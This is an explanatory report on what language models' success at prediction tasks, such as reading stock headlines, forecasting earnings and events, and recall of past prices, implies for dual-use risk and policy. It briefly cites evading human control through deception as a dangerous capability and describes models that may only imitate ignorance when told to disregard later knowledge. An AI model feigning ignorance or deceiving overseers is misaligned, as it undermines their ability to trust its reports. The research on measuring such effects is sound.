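# What language models' success at domain prediction tasks shows about dual-use risk

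## What is a prediction task, and what is a dual-use capability?

Large language models are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and that can then answer questions, summarize documents and write. Researchers have also used them to predict how a share price will react to news, whether an event in world politics will happen by a given date, and who wrote an unsigned text. Developers did not build the models for these tasks, so success at them raises the question of what else the same models can do, and who could use them to do it.

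In December 2023 the US health insurer Cigna abandoned a merger with its competitor Humana, and a headline read "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback". In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave this headline to OpenAI's model GPT-4. They told it to act as a financial expert and answer YES if the news was good for Humana's share price in the short term, NO if it was bad and UNKNOWN if it was uncertain. They also told it to explain its answer in one sentence. GPT-4 answered NO and explained that Humana could lose its acquisition premium, the extra amount investors pay for a share when they expect a buyer to bid for the whole company. A commercial news-analytics tool had rated the same headline as favorable to Humana.

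The headline doesn't mention Humana's share price. To infer the answer, a reader has to know that Humana was the takeover target, that the prospect of a takeover tends to raise a target's share price, and that this gain disappears when the bidder withdraws. People who worry about misuse care more about this kind of reasoning than about Humana. The same ability that helps an investor value a share could help someone work out where a stranger lives from her forum posts about her commute, the weather and a late train.

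### Predicting, remembering and reading

In a prediction task, a model uses the text or data it has to predict an outcome it has not been told, and the tester scores the answer against the actual outcome. The outcome can be an existing fact that the tester withholds from the model, such as who wrote an unsigned text.

Keeping the outcome from the model is hard because its training data may include it. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. For the version of GPT-4 that Lopez-Lira and Tang used, the cutoff was September 2021, more than two years before the Humana headline, so the training data could not have included how the shares closed that day. If the headline had been from 2019, GPT-4 might have been trained on reports of the aftermath and recalled the outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers call this memorization. It causes an error in historical tests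 called look-ahead bias, because the model already has information from after the date it is asked about. Besides choosing recent cases, testers can use masking, which is removing names, dates and figures from a text so that the model cannot recognize the case. The Humana headline would become something like "Company A calls off pursuit of Company B".

Even without memorization, a right answer can come from different abilities. Extraction is finding a fact stated in the text, such as that Cigna dropped the merger. Aggregation is combining facts scattered over many texts, such as listing every share sale by one director from five years of filings. Inference is reaching a conclusion that no single text states, such as that Humana's shares will probably fall because the hope of a takeover had been holding them up. A tester who sees only the word NO cannot tell which of these abilities produced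 it, or whether the model just made a crude association between "calls off" and bad news.

### How testers score predictions

The hit rate is the share of predictions, or of days, on which the predicted direction was right. The two counts can differ widely for the same predictions. Lopez-Lira and Tang count days. They form a portfolio that buys stocks whose news the model rates as good and bets against stocks whose news it rates as bad, and a day is a hit if the portfolio makes money. Suppose a model rates 100 headlines a day and gets 60 right, every stock moves by 1%, and the investor puts the same sum on each. The 60 gains outweigh the 40 losses, so the day is a hit. If every day went like this, the hit rate would be 100% by days and 60% by headlines.

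Hit rates also ignore the size of gains and losses. A strategy that gains 0.1% on nine days and loses 2% on the tenth has a hit rate of 90% but has lost about 1.1%. Finance researchers therefore also report the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility (the standard deviation) of that return. If a strategy returns 12% a year on average while safe government bills pay 2%, and its volatility is 10%, the ratio is (12 − 2) / 10 = 1. The same return with a volatility of 20% gives 0.5. Researchers usually annualize a ratio based on daily returns by multiplying it by the square root of the number of trading days in a year (about 252), so a daily ratio of 0.1 becomes about 1.6. Many published figures leave out trading costs, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that anyone could have earned the money.

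Forecasts of events are usually probabilities, and a common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

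Squaring the errors penalizes false confidence. If eight of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 0.8 each time averages 0.16, while one who says 0.99 each time averages a worse score of about 0.20, even though both leaned the right way on the same eight events. A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. If only one event in ten happens, someone who knows only that can say 0.1 every time and score 0.09, which looks excellent but shows no insight into any single case. A score therefore means little until it is compared with the score from using the base rate, human forecasters, or a simpler program on the same questions.

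### Where the term "dual use" comes from

A dual-use capability is an ability that serves legitimate purposes and can also cause serious harm. The term "dual-use" is much older than language models. In export policy, it describes goods with both civilian and military applications, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. About forty states coordinate their controls on such goods, and on conventional arms, through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In research policy, the distinction is between beneficial and harmful uses, whether or not they are military. An experiment that shows how a virus becomes more transmissible may help someone develop a vaccine, but it may also help someone who wants to cause harm. In 2012 the US government issued a policy for overseeing such "dual use research of concern"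 in the life sciences.

The term entered US policy on AI models with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw text without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition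 even if it had safeguards against such uses.

Those examples do not include predicting share prices or naming anonymous writers. A separate passage in the order, on privacy, describes how AI makes it easier to "extract, re-identify, link, infer, and act on sensitive information" about people. These are close to the skills that a prediction task may draw on, but the order did not connect them to the definition of a dual-use model.

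The definition required a model to be both general and capable of dangerous tasks, but later usage blurred the two criteria. In a report on model weights, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, treated "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it acknowledged that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities.

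Executive Order 14110 also called for guidelines on testing and managing these models. The task fell to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Safety Institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidelines were voluntary. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and the second put more weight on marginal risk, which is the additional or novel risk a model introduces compared with what people could already do without it.

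President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, five days after NIST released the second draft. Another order that month required officials to review every action agencies had taken under Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025). NIST collected comments on the draft until March 2025 and appears never to have issued a final version.

Their replacement is narrower and mostly not public. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, introduced the "covered frontier model", which agencies are to identify through a classified test of cyber capabilities, and asked companies to let the government examine such models before release. The Congressional Research Service likens this to the treatment of dual-use goods, though the review is voluntary. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities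 and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The White House finalized the framework in August, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still described it as unpublished in mid-October. NIST's institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The older term is still used there in its everyday sense. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that the center developed with the company Scale AI, and defines "dual-use" as technology that people could use for good or bad.

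### The argument from score to risk

No official definition settles whether a good prediction score is cause for concern. The argument that it is depends on three claims: the score reflects a real skill, the skill is general, and the general skill raises the risk of harm. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

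A model shows evidence of a real skill if it accurately predicts outcomes from after its knowledge cutoff, keeps most of its score when testers mask the text, and beats simple methods such as counting positive and negative words. If its score collapses on outcomes after the cutoff, the model was relying on memorized outcomes. If word-counting does as well, the model may have some skill, but that skill doesn't require a language model.

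General capability is the part of a model's performance that its scores on many different tests have in common. To show that skill at prediction belongs to it, researchers would have to test many models on many tasks and find that the models best at reading financial headlines also tend to be best at forecasting elections, identifying authors and solving problems unrelated to prediction. An experiment in which training on one kind of prediction improved another would be stronger evidence. If the models' rankings on these tests were unrelated, prediction skill could not be treated as part of general capability. NIST gave some reason to expect this when it warned that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about another, even when the two appear related. If prediction scores instead rise and fall exactly with every other score, they may well track general capability, but an assessor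 who already has the other scores learns nothing new from them.

The last step depends on people as much as on models. The key quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. The most direct evidence comes from trials that give one group a model and another group a search engine and textbooks, and compare their work on a harmful task or a safe stand-in for it. Records of actual misuse would also be evidence. Uplift matters to developers because some have committed to adding safeguards when their models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds.

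NIST explained why uplift may stay small even when a model is very capable. Serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. If an attack has four independent stages and the attacker has an even chance at each, the chance of success is 1 in 16. A model that guarantees success at one stage doubles this to 1 in 8, but the attacker would still probably fail. If another stage requires a laboratory that the attacker cannot get, the chance is zero with or without the model. The attacker may also have older tools that work better than the model.

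Some harms require far fewer steps beyond the prediction. In deanonymization, the linking of an unnamed text or record to a real person, the prediction is itself most of the harmful act. Someone who wants to expose an anonymous critic may need only the correct name. A model could be dangerous in this way without being good at anything else, so inferring risk from a real skill at this task doesn't require the claim about generality.

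## How well do language models predict from financial text?

The Humana headline is one of about 159,000 that Lopez-Lira and Tang gave to GPT-4. In the October 2025 version of their study, the headlines date from October 2021 to May 2024, all after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, and cover 4,123 US companies. About two thirds are from press releases. The researchers kept only items that a data vendor had rated fully relevant to the company, and dropped repeats of recent news and headlines that only reported a rise or fall in the share price.

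They scored YES as 1 (positive), UNKNOWN as 0 (neutral) and NO as −1 (negative). Overnight news makes up about four fifths of the sample. In the portfolio for that news, they bought 69 stocks with positive scores and bet against 20 with negative ones on an average day.

They then measured two returns, the initial reaction and the drift. For overnight news, the initial reaction is the change from the previous day's closing price to the next opening price, and the drift is the change from that opening to the close. For news released during trading hours, the initial reaction runs from the previous close to 15 minutes after the headline, and the drift from that day's close to the next day's.

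The portfolio gained from the initial reaction on 93.3% of days for overnight news and 88.8% for intraday news, with average returns of 3.06% and 4.44% a day. It gained from the drift on 58% and 55% of days. The average drift return for overnight news was 0.34% (34 basis points) a day before trading costs. The abstract's hit rate of "approximately 90%" is the share of days on which the portfolio gained from the initial reaction, but a reader could easily take it to mean that GPT-4 judges nine headlines in ten correctly.

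### What a hit rate of 93% means

Suppose a model makes 100 independent calls a day and each has a 55% chance of being right. On an average day it gets 55 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5, and it gets more than half right on about 82% of days. With 1,000 calls a day the figure would be 99.9%, even though the model would be no better at judging any single headline.

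The overnight portfolio held about 89 stocks a day. If all of them moved by the same amount, the investor put the same sum on each and the errors were independent, a model that was right on 58% of stocks would produce a gain on 93% of days. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of about 51% would produce a gain on 58% of days, as the drift portfolio did. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of GPT-4's accuracy, because real stocks move together and a few large moves can determine whether a portfolio gains that day.

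Lopez-Lira and Tang split each day's headlines by reading difficulty and formed a portfolio from each half. GPT-4's hit rate was 89% for the harder half and 91% for the easier half, but 93% for the two together. GPT-4 can't have been worse at both halves than at the whole, so the rates for the halves were lower because the smaller portfolios averaged out fewer errors.

A regression on single headlines better shows how well the score predicts individual reactions. Overnight, a change in score from −1 to 1 was associated with an initial reaction 2.65 percentage points higher. This relationship is strong and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the score and controls for company and date together accounted for only about 8% of the variation in reactions.

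Nobody outside the company could have earned the initial reaction anyway, because it is measured from the previous close, before the headline was published. A historical test can easily count this return as profit by mistake. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, used 2026 data to test a simple rule of buying a stock after a headline about better-than-expected earnings or a raised outlook, and betting against it after the reverse. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32 basis points a trade, because a headline published at 4:05 p.m. was treated as known at the 4:00 p.m. close. When he made the rule wait for the next opening, it lost 6.7 basis points a trade.

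Lopez-Lira and Tang avoid this error by separating the two returns. Their 93% measures how well GPT-4 reads, since the market's response is a fair check on whether it understood what a headline meant for a company. The task is also fairly easy, because each item is about a single company and is often clearly good or bad for it. News about the whole economy is harder to interpret. Strong employment figures, for instance, can lift share prices in one year and lower them in another, when investors fear that interest rates will rise. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw the next day's *Wall Street Journal* front page and bet on the S&P 500. They were right 51.5% of the time, and about 45% of them lost money.

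### What an investor could have kept

The drift is the part an outsider can trade on. Before trading costs, the overnight strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.97 and a cumulative return of around 700% over the sample period. But it replaced nearly all its holdings every day, with a turnover of about 190%. If each round trip (a purchase and the later sale) costs 10 basis points, trading uses up about 19 of the 34 basis points a day, and the Sharpe ratio falls to 1.29. At 20 basis points per round trip, costs come to about 38 basis points a day and the strategy loses money.

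Much of the profit also came from trades that are hard to make. Bets against stocks with bad news, which carry extra costs and restrictions, brought in 26 of the 34 basis points. Moving from a score of −1 to 1 went with about 98 basis points more drift for small companies (those below the 20th percentile of size on the New York Stock Exchange), compared with about 17 for the rest. Lopez-Lira and Tang accept that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited the pattern. When they left out small companies and shares priced at $5 or less, the strategy still returned over 300% before costs, so small stocks don't account for all of the profit.

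### Which models could do it

Lopez-Lira and Tang ran the same overnight test on 12 models. These are their results for eight of them:

| Model | Parameters | Hit rate by day, initial reaction | Hit rate by day, drift | Sharpe ratio, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | 93% | 58% | 2.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 93% | 56% | 1.66 |
| DistilBART-MNLI | under 0.4 billion | 87% | 56% | 1.26 |
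| BERT-Large | 0.34 billion | 70% | 50% | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 86% | 53% | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 55% | 53% | −0.11 |
| FinBERT | 0.11 billion | 90% | 48% | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 66% | 48% | −0.43 |

"Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?" concludes that financial reasoning is "an emerging capacity of complex LLMs", which appears only above a certain model size. GPT-4 performs best, and the oldest models do little better than guessing, but the models in between fit the theory less well. DistilBART-MNLI achieves a higher Sharpe ratio than Llama 2 70B with less than a hundredth of the parameters. FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, has a hit rate within three percentage points of GPT-4's on the initial market reaction, though it rated three quarters of the headlines as neutral and took no position on them. A hit rate of around 90%, measured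 by day, therefore doesn't require a model of GPT-4's size.

Chance also affects the ranking. The standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. For 670 trading days that is about 0.6, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.2 either way. The order of the models with ratios between 0.97 and 1.66 is therefore weak evidence that one predicts better than another, but GPT-4's lead is harder to attribute to chance.

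Later work also casts doubt on whether larger models predict better. In *DatedGPT* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a strict date limit on its training text earned 28.3 basis points per standard deviation of its signal, on 61,290 observations from 2014 to 2024. Llama 3.2 3B earned 29.5 and Gemma 3 4B earned 26.1. In *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) used front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* to predict the US market. The monthly share of headlines that GPT-3.5 rated as good predicted later returns, but GPT-4 gave slightly weaker results, and the much newer DeepSeek-R1 had no predictive power. Only good news predicted returns in their data, whereas Lopez-Lira and Tang found stronger drift after bad news. Most of Chen and colleagues' 1996–2022 sample also predates the models' knowledge cutoffs, so memorization could have helped. They argue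 that it did not, because GPT-3.5 did no worse after its cutoff.

### Which news separated large models from small ones

To compare models by subject, Lopez-Lira and Tang multiplied each score by the stock's return, so a NO on a stock that fell 2% counts as a gain of 2%. The first two columns of figures show how much more the larger model gained than the smaller one on the initial reaction, and the last shows GPT-4's gain on the drift. All figures are in basis points per headline, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

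| News type | GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B over 7B | GPT-4, drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share dealings by company insiders | 25.2 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| Healthcare conferences | 19.2 | 14.9 | 34.2 |
| Earnings and revenue | 15.4 | 315.7 | −4.7* |
| Clinical trials | 15.4 | 59.7 | −11.4* |
| Dividends | 0.2* | 6.3 | 22.3 |

Headlines about insider dealings are the best evidence for the idea that larger models reason better. A director may sell shares because she expects bad results or because she is buying a house, and the headline seldom shows which. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was largest on these headlines, and prices adjusted to them slowly. Lopez-Lira and Tang infer that investors react slowly to news when good reasoning is scarce.

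Dividend announcements don't fit the idea that prices drift more after news that is harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 read them as well as GPT-4 did, so they can't have been very hard to interpret, yet prices drifted almost as much after them as after insider dealings. Earnings news doesn't fit either, because the gap between the two Llama models was huge but prices didn't drift at all. That gap may exist because Llama 2 7B found, on average, fewer than one stock a day to bet against, so it would have missed nearly every bad earnings report however well it understood accounting.

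Lopez-Lira and Tang also tested whether ordinary statistics could make the same predictions. They fed embeddings of the headlines into a standard regression. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. They retrained the regression every month on the actual returns of the previous six months, while GPT-4 had no such training. With embeddings from OpenAI, the regression reached a hit rate of 84.6% on the initial overnight reaction, against GPT-4's 93.3%, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on the drift, against 2.97. On the smaller set of intraday news, the gap in Sharpe ratios was wider, at 1.71 against 2.63.

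The researchers see this as evidence that GPT-4 understands the headlines, while the regression only matches patterns and needs many examples to do it. The intraday result supports this interpretation. But overnight, the regression recovered most of the tradable signal, and its drift portfolio gained on slightly more days than GPT-4's (60% against 58%). The researchers had also left the regression's settings at their defaults. GPT-4's clearer advantage was that it worked without examples. This matters for misuse as well as investing, because a user needs no data set or statistical training.

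### Why the returns fell

The Sharpe ratio of the overnight strategy fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 from January to May 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang think investors' growing use of language models is a likely cause of the decline, and they built a theoretical model of how this would work.

Suppose a piece of news justifies a 3% rise in a stock's price. Attentive traders recognize this at once, inattentive traders initially think it justifies only 2%, and the two groups have equal weight in the price. The price first rises by 2.5%, then by the other 0.5% as the inattentive traders catch up. Anyone with a program that interprets the news correctly can earn that 0.5%, though other traders' unpredictable orders make the bet risky. If the inattentive traders start using the same program, the price rises by 3% immediately and the profit disappears.

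The dates only partly support this. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, but the ratio fell from 6.54 to 3.68 over a year in which most investors had neither. Lopez-Lira and Tang point to the release of GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and to research showing that hedge funds adopted generative AI that year. They call their evidence suggestive and say changing market conditions may also have contributed.

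Publication may also have contributed to the decline. Returns to trading signals tend to fall once the signals are known, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, an audit of research on trading with language models. Lopez-Lira and Tang posted the first version of their paper in April 2023, so publication could explain some of the decline after that date but none before it. GPT-4's knowledge may also have become outdated, since by 2024 the text it was given covered companies and products that had appeared after its training. Some of the drop may be due to chance. By the rule of thumb above, the margin of error is about 4 either way for a single quarter and about 3 for five months, so the ranges for 2021 and 2024 overlap, even though the ratio fell in every period.

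Yearly hit rates for the initial reaction would help separate these explanations. If GPT-4 matched the initial reaction as well in 2024 as in 2021 while the drift shrank, the change would be in the market, not the model.

### Predicting earnings from company accounts

Company earnings are a better test of predictive skill than share prices, because share prices already reflect other people's predictions. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4 financial statements in a standard format and asked whether earnings would rise or fall. They masked company names to guard against memorization and included no accompanying text. GPT-4 was right in about 60% of cases, compared with about 53% for professional analysts, and its advantage was larger in cases that analysts found difficult. It did about as well as a machine-learning model built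 for the task.

These percentages count companies and the 93% counts days, so they aren't comparable. A model with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 independent calls a day would get a majority right on about 97% of days. By that measure, the earnings result looks at least as good as the headline result, and its margin over analysts is a modest seven points. However, Nikolaev withdrew the arXiv version of the paper in February 2025, so until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that language models beat analysts.

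### Trading in real time

In a live test, a model trades or predicts before anyone knows the outcome, so neither memorization nor a wrongly dated headline can help it. Such tests are rare. Zhang found 75 papers with a trading test, of which six were live and 51% deducted no trading costs. (He used language models to classify the papers, with a script to check their quotations, and he sells research tools in this field.)

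The best-known live contests are Alpha Arena's, run by the start-up Nof1. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that in the first, which ended on November 3, 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks with $10,000 each and the same prompts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok each lost between 40% and 60%, and GPT-5 came last with $4,126. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

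Nof1 then had eight models trade US technology stocks under four sets of rules, with $10,000 per model for each set. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of the money over two weeks, and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Four of those six came from Grok 4.20, which made money under every set of rules and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. That could be skill, but the four contests took place in the same market over the same short period, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent successes.

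Across 11 trading contests that the blog Flat Circle tracked, at least one model made money every time, but the median model was profitable in only two. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that models are good at research but bad at weighing the different influences on a share price, and trade at the wrong time, in the wrong amounts and too often. Under identical instructions, Qwen made 1,418 trades and Grok 4.20 made 158. Results were better on the narrower task of forecasting corporate earnings, for which the investment firm Intelligent Alpha gives ten models filings, analysts' forecasts and a limited number of web searches.

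Language models have done better in academic contests, partly because of how the contests are scored. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng, Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) had several trading programs make one decision a day for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, using simulated money. They report "genuine reasoning ability", but a program running on GPT-4.1 gained 40.8% on Tesla shares, less than the 46.9% gain from simply holding them. Its Sharpe ratio was slightly higher, at 6.47 against 6.00, but over two months the margin of error is about 5 either way. The formula for returns deducts no costs. Changing the language model affected the results less than changing the program around it.

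The 50-day live test in *LiveTradeBench* (2025) bears more directly on general capability, because models with high scores on standard benchmarks did not reliably trade better. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulated US stock market contest, begun in November 2025, in which models that explained financial concepts well also often struggled to trade on them. Results were more favorable in *AI-Trader* (2025), a live test on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. Models beat the market more readily where trading was heavy, and good risk control mattered most for doing well across markets. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) recorded a model's assessments of stocks as it made them and reports that they predict returns.

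A live test happens only once, which makes luck hard to rule out. Wang therefore replayed three periods of market history, giving the models each headline only after the minute it was published and deducting costs. In 91 runs, six models from four companies traded 56 large US stocks. Returns from two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while those of the best and worst models of 2026 differed by 8.7 points. In the typical run, the market and common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. No run showed a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting their contribution.

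All five models that traded regularly bought the stocks with the most positive headlines. This did not improve their returns, because the tone of the news had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. In follow-up runs, two of the models earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a similar result from a Tsinghua University test on masked Chinese stocks. Five of ten models beat the index, one of them returning 85.3% against the index's 36.9%, but the part of the return due to picking stocks was 0.2% for the best model and negative for the others.

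Wang's results are consistent with those of Lopez-Lira and Tang, because his models traded shares of large companies once a week, while the drift that GPT-4 predicted lasted about two days and was concentrated in small companies. He also used small and mid-sized models, so the strongest systems of 2026 might have done better. But his models, like GPT-4, could usually tell good news from bad, and the price had already moved by the time they could place an order.

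## How much of a high score is memory?

Lopez-Lira and Tang could rule out memory because every headline they used was newer than GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. Many tests of language models on historical data don't have this protection.

### Two sources of look-ahead bias

In finance, look-ahead bias usually comes from the input data. Wang's first calculation, for example, treated the 4:05 p.m. headline as known at 4:00 p.m. A test that starts in 2005 but uses today's S&P 500 companies is also biased, because it leaves out the ones that failed in between. A careful researcher can find such errors by checking the date of every item of data.

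A language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that developers set through training, are a second source of later information because they carry traces of text from every year up to the cutoff. The model can therefore use this information even when every input has the right date. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this "parametric look-ahead bias" and note that audits of the data cannot detect it.

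*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a tester asking a model whether the tone of a 2007 article about housing is optimistic. The model's training data included many accounts of the 2008 crash, so the model may call the article negative where one trained only on text up to 2007 would have called it optimistic.

### Why the answers cannot separate skill from recall

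Lopez-Lira and colleagues turn this worry into a formal argument. Let Q be a question asked as of a past date t, θ the real model's parameters, and θₜ the parameters that the same training would have produced only from text up to t. Let A(θ, Q) be the real model's answer. The tester wants A(θₜ, Q), the answer of a model that could not have known the outcome, but can only observe A(θ, Q) because that other model doesn't exist.

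Suppose the real model is asked whether a share price rose after some news in 2018, and it correctly answers "up". If the date-limited model would also have answered "up", the answer reflects skill. If it would have answered "down", the real model was right only because it recalled the rise. The tester sees "up" in both cases and can't tell which one applies. A wrong answer is just as ambiguous, because it could be a failed forecast or a repetition of what commentators expected at the time, which was also in the training data.

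The real model's answers therefore don't rule out any possible value of A(θₜ, Q). Statisticians call such a quantity non-identified, and collecting more answers of the same kind does not help. Telling the model to use only what people knew before 2010 doesn't help either, because an instruction changes the input but not θ. The argument also applies to attempts to make a model forget by training it further, since someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell whether the information is gone or the model has learned not to output it.

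This proof covers only what can be inferred from the answers alone. It doesn't show that memory produced any particular score, and a historical accuracy of 60% could be entirely due to skill. A tester who makes assumptions about how recall works can learn more.

Some tasks do not have this problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if A(θₜ, Q) and A(θ, Q) are the same, meaning that later knowledge makes no difference to the answer. To check this in practice, they ask whether an analyst would answer differently if she knew what happened next. Knowing would not change how she copies out names and reported figures or identifies a document's language, but it might change how she judges sentiment, makes forecasts, or decides which documents are similar or important.

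Old documents are usually safe for testing extraction but seldom for testing inference, and the two can be hard to tell apart. "Extract all risks mentioned in this 2007 earnings call" looks like extraction, but it requires judging what counts as a risk, and a model trained on histories of the financial crisis may pick out the dangers that later materialized.

### What GPT-4o could recall

To find out how much a model had memorized, Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, whose cutoff was October 2023, only the date and asked for the closing level of the S&P 500 on 8,488 trading days. Its average error was 0.6%, and its figures implied the right direction of daily change on 81% of days. For days after the cutoff, the error was 17% and the direction was right 46% of the time.

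They then repeated the test with the previous two days' closing levels in the question. The average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% from before it, because the index rarely moves far in a day. The model still predicted the direction correctly only 54% of the time after the cutoff, against 81% before. A tester who looked only at the size of the errors would have missed the effect of memory.

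Recall also varied with company size. In roughly the last ten years before the cutoff, the month-end prices GPT-4o recalled implied the right direction of price movement 80% of the time for the largest fifth of companies and 49% for the smallest fifth, so a historical test on a few famous stocks is the most exposed to memorization.

The researchers next used the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model, to tell GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010. They then asked it for US economic growth in each quarter. GPT-4o was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5% in 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and in 98.0% of those between 2010 and its real cutoff, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time.

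The 40% is based on at most six quarters, and GPT-4o correctly said whether growth had risen or fallen in every one. That is too few quarters to show how well GPT-4o forecasts growth, but enough to rule out skill as the explanation for the 98%. A forecaster who is right 98% of the time has less than one chance in 5,000 of missing three or more out of six.

The instruction had more effect when the researchers also put it in the user's message. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010 and was right on 69% of the other 13. By the formal argument, this lower score is no easier to interpret than the higher one, because the model may only have been imitating ignorance.

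The same thing happens outside finance. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the questions had been settled before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest were settled after every cutoff. The models did better on the older questions, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

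Not knowing the outcomes is a better explanation than difficulty for the worse scores on newer questions. The researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which came before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23.

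The models' written reasoning gave almost no sign of recall, so a reader cannot rule it out by checking that an explanation sounds like a forecast. Over 98% of the explanations did not mention anything after the date limit. Models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned later events least often, yet they had the largest remaining gap, 0.086 against 0.064 for the others when they answered directly.

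### A test for recall

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test that works on data from before a model's cutoff. It compares cases where the model seems to recall the outcome with cases where it does not. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, whose cutoff is December 2023, using 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023.

The researchers first asked Llama about a company and a date without supplying any news. In one example, they asked whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on July 29, 2020, and told the model to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Kodak had announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs the day before, and its shares traded up about 318% on July 29.

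A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, and researchers can read these probabilities. Gao and colleagues define the lookahead propensity as P(up) + P(down), the combined probability that the model answers "up" or "down". It is close to 1 when the model is likely to answer with a direction and close to 0 when it is likely to answer "unknown". For Kodak, P(up) was about 0.9999, although the question didn't mention the loan. If Llama then rates the loan headline as good for the share price, nobody can tell whether it assessed the loan or recalled the jump.

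A model can commit to a direction and be wrong, so its recall has to be checked for real information. The difference P(up) − P(down) predicted the next day's return in the half of the sample with the higher propensity, but not in the other half. The propensity also behaved as a measure of memory should, averaging about 0.88 for 2020, when newspapers covered share prices heavily, and staying below 0.0001 in all 7,806 questions about 2024, after the cutoff.

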